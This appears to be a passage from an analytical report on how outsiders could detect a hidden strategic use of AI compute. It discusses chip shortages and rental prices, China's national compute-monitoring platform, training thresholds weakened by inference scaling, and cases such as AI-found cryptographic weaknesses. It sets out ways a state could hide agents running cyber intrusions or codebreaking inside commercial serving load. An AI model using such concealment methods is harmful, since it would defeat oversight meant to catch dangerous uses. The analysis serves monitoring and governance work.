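Rationing was already widespread in November, when the research firm Futurum surveyed companies that use AI. The analyst Nick Patience reports that in the previous 30 days, limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of those using Claude, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Comparing competitors should help reveal a diversion of compute at one company, since a general rise in demand would affect all of them. But this gap has an obvious commercial explanation, because Anthropic rents most of its chips and its sales were growing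 quickly, while Google owns more chips than anyone else. A sudden widening of the gap would be better evidence of a diversion than its size.

Chip rental prices are even harder to interpret. They rose and fell several times in 2026, and each time there was a commercial or political explanation.

| Period in 2026 | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First half | A one-year lease on an H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and chips for rent on demand sold out | 中财网 |
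| 30 May | The hourly rate for an Nvidia B200 reached $6.11, then fell back | TechNews |
| Late August to November | B200 rents rose 48% overall | Parekh |
| Early to late November | B200 rents fell about 9% from their peak | Parekh |

The lease prices come from 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), which relies on unnamed analysts and is the weakest of these sources. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) cites figures from Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents. Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) also uses Ornn's data.

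Parekh also explains the fall in November. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, partly because a large supply of newer Nvidia chips was due in 2027. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this decision freed over 80% of the computing power that 10,000 agents would need with the tenfold allowance. It came only weeks after reports that Anthropic was short of capacity. A company can need newer chips and still give up old ones, so an outsider who saw only the reported shortage or only the lease decision would get the wrong impression. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that other developers had also rented more capacity than they needed.

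In China, a shortage would have another possible explanation. According to Parekh, new American rules block Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese companies may have been renting about as much computing power abroad as they owned, so losing some of the rented power could raise prices and tighten limits at home. An analyst might mistake these changes for signs that the government had taken chips for a secret project.

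Shortages could still expose a very large diversion. If a company withdrew half its serving capacity overnight, the added strain on the remaining capacity would equal that from almost four months of demand growth. Customers would complain immediately, and the company would have to explain why. A state could avoid this by taking chips gradually as new ones arrived.

### Idle chips and shared clouds

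A company that buys enough chips for its busiest hour has spare chips for much of the day. If demand on OpenAI's 840,000 serving H100-equivalents rises and falls smoothly between 50% and 100% of capacity, 420,000 are idle at the quietest hour. Even with the tenfold allowance, OpenAI could run 10,000 agents for all but about six hours around the daily peak without taking chips from customers. Agents that search for software flaws or work on a proof can pause for those six hours with little harm, but agents in the middle of an intrusion may not be able to.

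Real companies probably have less spare capacity than this, because research jobs can fill the quiet hours and off-peak discounts such as Anthropic's move customers' work into them. Companies have less reason to use every chip when chips are plentiful, so a strategic use is easier to hide in idle capacity then. China may have more idle capacity. Official figures put 71.4% of its computing facilities in use. If that percentage also applied to AI chips, 315,000 to 630,000 H100-equivalents would be idle, depending on how officials count capacity.

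If a state rents servers or buys tokens through an ordinary commercial account, the cloud company counts that work as serving load. When the analyst subtracts serving load from the total, the hidden use comes out as zero, even if every measurement is perfect.

The amounts of compute involved can be very small. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in *The Epoch Brief* in which GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. At the May peak price, $1,000 would rent one B200 for less than a week.

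The technical demands of such work are no longer unusual either. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now tests how well servers handle long agent sessions, whose KV caches can outgrow the chips' own memory and spill into ordinary memory and storage drives. An analyst who learned that a data centre had bought extra storage for this purpose could conclude only that it runs agents. The cloud company knows more, including who pays for the account and perhaps what the agents write, but it may not know whom the customer works for.

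### China's own records

China's government has been building a system that could give it much better measurements of computing power than foreigners have. In September 2026 it announced that its China Computing Power Platform could monitor computing power nationwide. Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) reports that the platform connects the systems of 31 provincial-level regions and has collected billions of monitoring records. It also mentions earlier problems, including unclear totals and monitoring delays, so Chinese officials may not have had a reliable count until recently.

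CAICT, the research institute behind the 500 trillion token figure, began building the platform with industry partners in 2017. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *中国算力平台：全国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), only ten provinces were connected in August 2025. Citing Chinese media, Sputnik reports that the platform gives officials a real-time picture of computing across the country, which they can use for policy and regulation. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more automated monitoring and better matching of supply with demand, state television reported. China Daily reports that CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told the conference where the government made the announcement that the focus of policy had moved from building facilities to whether people can find, schedule and use them.

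Estimates of foreign computing power are much less certain. Bogaart and colleagues put China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10%, while Epoch AI's earlier estimate gave Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two estimates measure different things, because a foreign company can own chips in China and a Chinese company can own chips abroad. Still, the gap of about five percentage points amounts to about a million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

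If the platform records how busy each site is, Chinese officials could estimate capacity in use far more precisely than any foreign analyst. They might notice a company or a province using chips for an undeclared project. The announcements don't specify whether the records identify customers or jobs, or how much of the data operators report themselves. Connecting a province's platform doesn't mean that every data centre in the province sends in readings. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) mentions more than 200 service providers on the platform's marketplace, but a company that uses its own chips doesn't need to sell through it.

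A foreign intelligence service that obtained these records could replace hundreds of separate estimates with one set of figures. It could track changes at each site and learn the normal daily pattern, which would remove much of the error in the subtraction. It would still have to distinguish an army's AI agents from a software company's if both appeared in the records as a busy data centre owned by China Mobile.

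The Chinese government could also leave its most sensitive sites out of the system. But a foreign intelligence service with the records could compare them with satellite images, and a large building that uses a lot of power but is missing from the records would be an obvious place to investigate. Listing the site under an ordinary commercial tenant's name would probably be safer. Only the people who assigned the work would then know what the site was doing, and the officials who run the platform might know no more than the foreign service.

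## How warning indicators based on training runs hold up

Outsiders can seldom identify a strategic use of inference while it is running, so analysts would prefer to learn of a capability before anyone uses it. Watching for large training runs gives them that warning only if models with more training compute are more capable, outsiders can see the runs, and a run begins months before the capability appears. Test-time scaling makes all three conditions less likely to hold.

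### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Several laws use training compute to help decide which AI developers to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue test to decide which companies must follow its transparency rules.

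*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains that training compute is an appealing indicator because it broadly tracks performance, a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. The article recommends using a threshold only as a filter to select models for closer examination. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that in practice even regulators rely on the figures that developers report. A foreign analyst may not get those figures.

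An indicator based on pre-training could have misled an analyst tracking OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet GPT-5 outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. The analyst would have issued a warning for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5.

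### The dispute over thresholds

Ord objects that an operator can use more inference compute at deployment to raise a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 after its operator multiplies inference compute by 10,000. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold would cover this model. Ord has since softened this conclusion. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from early 2025, Ord expected rapid scaling of this kind to "derail" governance based on training thresholds, while the October version says it could "potentially undermine" them. It also says that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, because they benefit from extra inference too.

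Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari describes four ways around a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use more inference compute. The first three involve further training, which an outsider might notice, but extra inference involves none.

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 workshop paper by Caparelli Piochi, describes three gaps in rules that focus on training. One of them, "threshold decoupling", is the problem Ord identified. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold. The example shows that a developer could match a leading model while staying below the threshold, but since o1 also reasoned at length, it doesn't show that extra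 inference made up for a smaller training run.

"Evaluation staleness" arises when testers use a fixed inference budget and an operator later uses a larger one. Caparelli Piochi notes that a smaller model with extended reasoning can outperform a model fourteen times larger that runs at standard settings. An analyst who tests a foreign model through an ordinary account therefore learns only a lower bound on what its owner can get from it. "Reasoning opacity" means that auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect how it reached its answer. Hidden reasoning also prevents an analyst from seeing how much inference the operator used.

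To close these gaps, Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare their maximum reasoning budget, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. A foreign analyst can't require any of this, but can run the tests on any model with public weights.

Ruiloba Portilla argues, in reply to Ord, that training still limits what inference can add. In the benchmark data, models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget, and the returns from more inference diminished in every release period. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may well stop improving before it performs like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for gains from inference.

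This reply is weakest for the uses that concern intelligence services most. The data don't cover repeated attempts that are checked automatically, the method that suits cyber operations and codebreaking. They also can't be used to tell whether returns are diminishing more slowly for models with the same amount of training.

### A correction for extra inference

An analyst can use both sides of this dispute to correct an estimate of training compute. Suppose that one order of magnitude of training compute is worth k orders of magnitude of inference compute. If an operator multiplies inference by m, the model performs roughly like one with

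equivalent training compute = actual training compute × m^(1/k),

until it reaches its plateau. Most of the published estimates put k between 1 and 2, so 100 times more inference acts like 10 to 100 times more training. The table applies the formula to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The middle column uses Ruiloba Portilla's estimate.

| Inference multiplied by | k = 1 | k = 1.4 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
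| 10 | 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10^29 | 7.2 × 10^27 | 10^27 |

The last row is not very reliable, because gains often stop within a few orders of magnitude. If this model plateaued at 30 times the usual inference, the equivalent training compute at k = 1.4 would never exceed about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, however large the inference budget. Ord's example fits the formula with a k of about 1.3, but only if the gains continue across all four orders of magnitude.

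The formula can also show when extra inference compute is too small to fully explain a result. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Even at k = 1, those tokens would make up for a training run at most 2.5 times smaller. If DeepSeek's training run was smaller than that, better methods or the choice of benchmarks probably explain the rest.

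Choosing m is hard because ordinary commercial models already reason at length. If a foreign model's normal setting already accounts for a factor of 10 out of the 100, only the remaining factor of 10 counts. At k = 1.4, the model then gains a factor of 5 instead of 27. The corrected figure applies only to the tasks that get the larger budget.

Both k and the plateau depend on the task. Medical conversations may need almost no correction. For tasks whose results can be checked automatically, the older estimate is that a million times more inference compute can substitute for a thousand times more training compute, which would make a 10^25 FLOP model perform like a 10^28 FLOP one. A million attempts would be affordable at a dollar each, but not if each cost as much as a simulated network attack.

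Other improvements can be as large as the correction for inference. The law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about sixfold in two years. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that specialised data can have the same effect as 1,000 times more pre-training, and a state may have secret data of this kind on software flaws or weapons. The analyst's starting estimate of 10^25 FLOP is also uncertain. If it could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the corrected range for 100 times more inference runs from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

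For a model with public weights, an analyst can measure the gains directly instead of using the formula, by running the model on relevant tasks with 1, 10 and 100 times the usual inference compute. This would show where the gains stop on those tasks, although a state might get better results with its own harness and data.

The formula also gives a way to choose a lower threshold. An analyst who worries about models as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP could start watching runs at 10^25, which leaves room for 10 to 100 times more inference but means following more runs. Ord suggests that regulators use a similar two-part rule, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and perhaps 10^24 for those post-trained to use a lot of inference. Since leading developers now commonly train models to reason, the lower threshold might soon apply to most of their models. *Hardware-Level Governance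 of AI Compute* reports an opposite recommendation, to raise the European threshold to 10^26 because training runs keep growing.

### Inference inside training

Inference during training needs separate treatment because its gains end up in the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model uses ordinary inference to make several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. SemiAnalysis reports that developers use anywhere from a few attempts per question to hundreds.

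Developers also use inference to make synthetic data. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, did this for a model it released in May 2026. An agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model in training had to rebuild it so that the program passed its original tests again. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version.

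In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model needs only a modest training run, so *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* treats distillation as separating a system's capabilities from the original run. A state laboratory could buy the outputs from a company abroad. The large training run and the inference that produced those outputs would then both have happened on someone else's chips. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the proposed reforms don't cover this route.

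According to Epoch AI, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until reasoning models appeared in late 2024. It cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, fast enough to close that gap in eight months. By July 2025, xAI was reportedly using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, which fits this pace.

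Some products have since gone further. Digital Applied reports that Cursor used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the underlying model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic that attributes about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to Cursor's own further training and reinforcement learning. Both accounts are second-hand, and Cursor isn't typical, because it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. But that makes it a useful case for analysts. Someone watching Cursor for a large pre-training run would have found none, because Moonshot had already done it in another country.

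Much of this post-training compute is inference. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning had the 1-to-4 split between training and inference that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites, inference would have made up about 40% of its total training compute.

Whether such a model exceeds a threshold depends on which compute the analyst counts. According to the law journal article, most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU's rule also includes compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. Suppose a base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and 85% of the total compute came later. The total would be 2 × 10^25, twice the European threshold, while the pre-training run alone would be less than a third of the threshold. Ruiloba Portilla examines a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that addresses this with separate limits, which would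 prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23.

A unit of reinforcement-learning compute and a unit of pre-training compute don't improve performance equally. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who spends $2 million on reasoning post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training, instead of $200 million, to reach the same performance. These early gains were cheap because post-training started at such a small scale. Ord read OpenAI's charts for o1 as showing that 100 times more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI hesitates to conclude much from slopes based on a few points and an axis without numbers.

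Adding Epoch AI's tenfold saving to the full correction for inference would count some of the gain twice, because part of that saving comes from the model's longer reasoning at deployment.

### Training that looks like serving

Inference during training also makes runs harder to detect, because a developer can generate the practice attempts at scattered sites. When Cursor trained Composer 2, the version before 2.5, it ran the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each step, the training cluster sent out only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Two sites sharing an ordinary pre-training run of that size would exchange about 2 terabytes per step, hundreds of times as much.

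Traffic on that scale could easily go unnoticed at a large data centre, and the remote clusters would look like ordinary inference clusters because they do run inference. The weight updates still take place on closely linked chips, so an analyst might recognise training at one site but miss most of the compute behind it. With a ratio of 1 to 4, the recognisable part would be a fifth of the total.

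Even the chips an analyst finds are harder to convert into FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training, but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours for the same number of operations, so an analyst who mistook it for pre-training would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of two. The study's main finding is that most of the research compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went to things other than final training runs, such as experiments. A busy research cluster is therefore weak evidence that a new model is coming soon.

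Some training now uses customers' own requests. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the company collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and releases an updated model every five hours. The same computation serves a customer and supplies a practice attempt for training, so even a perfect classifier couldn't label it as only training or only serving.

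### How much warning is left

Pre-training a frontier model still takes months, but a run of any fixed size is getting shorter. Its length is

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of rated speed).

At 25% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s take about 47 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 take less than five. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If one run can use a whole site efficiently, the shortest possible time for a run of a given size has halved every seven months too. Frontier runs remain long because developers keep making them larger, but a run just above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP could finish within days at one of the largest sites.

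Reinforcement learning can also be quick. Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Over its full 40-day run, each cycle of play and training averaged about 50 minutes. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so practice is far easier to score than most real work. Cursor's repeated updates brought smaller gains, making its agent's edits about 2% more likely to last.

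A larger inference budget on existing weights needs no training, so the only delay is the time the task takes. If an operator gives a ten-minute task 100 times as much compute, the answer takes about 17 hours when the model works in one long session, but ten minutes when it makes 100 attempts at once on separate chips. A network intrusion that uses 100 million tokens takes about six hours at the speed assumed earlier, and the repeated Fermat proof took a little over a day.

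The operator may have been preparing for longer than hours or days. Someone has to build the harness, and Ord notes that getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. This work could easily take months, but it needs few chips and gives a foreign analyst little to see. In Grabo's terms, a pre-training run can still provide strategic warning, while a sudden increase in inference would provide tactical warning at best.

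### What training indicators are still good for

A large pre-training run remains the clearest sign that a developer is making a new base model, and the base model affects how much capability later post-training and inference can add. Developers still do such runs. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It said the training site, Colossus 2, has a million H100-equivalents. An analyst who detected a run like that could expect a more capable system some months later and start estimating what it might do with 100 times the usual inference.

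Analysts should therefore watch more closely once a training run ends. OpenAI's 18 months of improvement on GPT-4o came after the visible training run was over. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. An analyst can ask the same about a rival state, using a list of the models it can already run, their corrected training compute and the number of chips available. The list should include strong models with public weights, whoever trained them.

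New data centres are still worth tracking because their capacity limits both the size of the next training run and the number of tasks that can have a very large inference budget. Signs of reinforcement learning are less informative because developers now do it continually, but an unusually large run on an existing model would still be a reason to test that model again.

Seeing no large training run is much less reassuring than it used to be. It makes a new frontier base model less likely, but it can't rule out a new cyber capability from a year-old model. It can still help explain an unexpected gain. If a rival's system made gains that would normally take 1,000 times more training, on tasks that can't be checked automatically, extra inference alone would be an unlikely cause. The analyst should then look for a training run that everyone missed, distillation from a stronger model, or a new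 method.

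## How recent capability jumps became known to outsiders

Several AI capabilities have appeared suddenly since 2024. The public record usually shows how outsiders learned of them. It sometimes also shows how much of the gain came from extra inference compute and how many chips the work needed.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders first heard about the work behind o1 from insiders, about ten months before OpenAI released the model. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project, now called Strawberry, was meant to improve the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The Information wrote in August that OpenAI had already shown Strawberry to American national-security officials. OpenAI released a preview of o1 to the public on 12 September.

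None of these reports relied on evidence about chips. OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, so outsiders had no new pre-training run to detect. Extra inference explains part of o1's improvement, but even OpenAI's most compute-intensive result on the AIME mathematics exam, which used 1,000 answers to each problem, would have needed little compute. The two 2024 exams had 30 problems between them. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the total was 300 million tokens. One rack running a model like Kimi K2.6 could generate that many in about 12 minutes.

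Outsiders learned of R1 in stages from DeepSeek's own announcements. In November 2024, DeepSeek opened a preview to the public and published a chart showing that the model's AIME accuracy rose as it reasoned for longer. A month later, its technical report on another model, DeepSeek-V3, mentioned that DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to help train V3. DeepSeek released R1 with its weights on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day as investors reacted, although the preview had been public for two months.

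DeepSeek's paper on R1 partly separates the effects of training and inference. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME accuracy of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0%, through both better weights and longer reasoning. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%, a gain that came only from extra inference.

In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that the reinforcement learning had run on 512 H800 chips, taking about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips had less than 1% of the estimated computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus. They would have drawn less than a megawatt. Pre-training V3, the model R1 was built on, took four times as many chips for just under two months. Satellite surveys that are dependable only for sites above about 100 megawatts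 would probably have missed both the reinforcement learning and the pre-training.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. The model must have had this capability earlier, but outsiders can't tell from the manuscripts how much earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

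A single prompt means that people gave the model little help, but the model may still have used a lot of inference compute, because an agent can work for days after one prompt or start thousands of attempts by itself. But OpenAI got these results by treating thousands of problems in much the same way, without researchers steering the work on each one, so a stronger model is a likelier explanation than unusually large amounts of compute on a few chosen problems.

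OpenAI could test how much of the improvement came from inference compute by giving an older model the budget the new model had, and giving the new model a much smaller one. If the older model then solved 50 problems and the new one solved 300, most of the improvement would have come from the model. An outsider can't run either test on unreleased weights.

The computing needed could also have varied widely. Each problem might have taken 100 million tokens, about as many as one of AISI's simulated network attacks, with the same very long inputs. A single rack running a model like Kimi K2.6 could then have finished all 4,000 problems in about three and a half days, or 35 days with the tenfold allowance for a more demanding model. If each problem instead took as many output tokens as Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the work would have occupied about 300 racks for a month,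 or 3,000 with the allowance. That is 3% to 31% of OpenAI's estimated computing power at the end of 2025. Even with perfect knowledge of OpenAI's other work, an analyst could have detected the work only if it used at least a third of that computing power, slightly more than the top of this range.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months", while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders can't establish when the capability first existed.

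VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that they were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei does not name the sources for this account.

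Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had given outsiders a hint in July. It described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the post gave readers reason to expect that the next models would find more weaknesses.

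The HAWK attack also gives a rough idea of how much hardware such research needs. The model finished the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. One agent running a model like Kimi K2.6 for that long would need about a quarter of a chip, or two to three chips with the tenfold allowance. A team of 1,000 agents would need between 3 and 34 racks.

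By late November, people outside the companies knew that something was coming but had the details wrong. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that an AI model had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, recounts that an Anthropic engineer then shared a link to an unpublished statement by a panel of cryptographers, and that Elon Musk wrote of hearing the RSA rumour "from a few people".

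Germany's cybersecurity agency announced on 30 November that its experts were reviewing the RSA claim (The Straits Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). The agency may have known more than it told reporters, but publicly it was responding to a rumour on social media.

The panel's statement turned out to be about a different discovery. Later that day, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards designed to resist quantum computers. One described a quantum attack that would take far more than 2^1000 operations, too many to be a practical threat. An analyst could easily have concluded that these papers explained all the rumours.

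Two days later, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. At the time it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to those papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

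According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the Financial Times reported the two laboratories' role the same day, and the laboratories confirmed it in a joint statement two days later. The British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so nothing in the public record suggests that even a close ally detected it independently.

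Extra compute may matter more for cracking encryption than it did for the discovery. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. This could mean more inference, to take the mathematics further, or ordinary computing, to carry out an attack the models have already worked out. For inference, a thousand attempts the size of the Fermat project, spread over a month, would need 1% to 8% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Outsiders have no comparable figure for ordinary computing, because the amount needed depends on the attack.

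Outsiders can't check the December findings either. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a cryptography blog post from July, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up of an existing attack is much harder to check. Because the methods are secret, outsiders can rely only on what the companies and the two governments say.

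### Faster research at Anthropic

In another case, outsiders learned of a change in the pace of AI research because Anthropic gave an evaluator, METR, access to internal information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes this access as extensive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company from August, and their combined time was equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

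METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

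METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. Anthropic's researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, which takes inference compute, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the gain came from running more agents and how much from using better ones.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a slightly different impression from the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated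 a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this judgment on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

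Public compute estimates could hardly have revealed the change. Epoch AI's high estimate of Anthropic's chip fleet at the end of 2025 is twice its low estimate, and the fleet was growing anyway. A company can also run better agents on the same number of chips.

### Why a rival might reveal less

American companies have strong reasons to publicise what their models can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to reassure governments as well as investors. A state laboratory that finds a way into foreign networks has no customers or shareholders, so it lacks these commercial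 reasons to disclose it.

The December discovery also spread because its finders wanted defenders to act on it, so the NSA, allied agencies and large technology companies all had to know something about it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects public reactions, including one from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who wrote that the company had received a briefing. Eight companies issued a joint appeal on the day of the NSA's warning. Each briefing added people who might talk. A state that wanted to exploit such a weakness could restrict knowledge of it to a small team, so the speed of the American disclosures is weak evidence of how long a rival could keep a secret.

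Insiders can still reveal such a secret, and in the o1 case they gave outsiders the earliest notice. But the RSA rumour shows that a report can be right that a laboratory has discovered something and wrong about what it discovered. An agency can use such a rumour to decide whom to question, which documents to reread and which of its own systems to check.

Defensive behaviour can hint at a capability jump even when nobody discloses it. Replacing the cryptography in a country's banks and military networks is expensive and disruptive, so a sudden order to do it within months would be a strong indicator by Grabo's test of cost. The companies moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. If a foreign government suddenly told its ministries to abandon a specific algorithm, analysts should ask what the government had learned.

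The obvious explanation for a move to post-quantum encryption is fear of quantum computers, which had already led governments to plan one. An American executive order from June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network already used one of the post-quantum standards, so a further increase might not look unusual. A sudden change to a deadline would be stronger evidence of an AI capability gain than the move itself.

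Governments can also respond differently to the same discovery. Britain's NCSC confirmed the weaknesses but kept its existing timetable, with the highest-priority systems due to switch by the end of 2030, so someone who watched only British deadlines would have noticed nothing. A state planning to exploit a weakness might replace the vulnerable cryptography only on its most secret networks, where foreigners can't easily see the change, and leave everyone else exposed.

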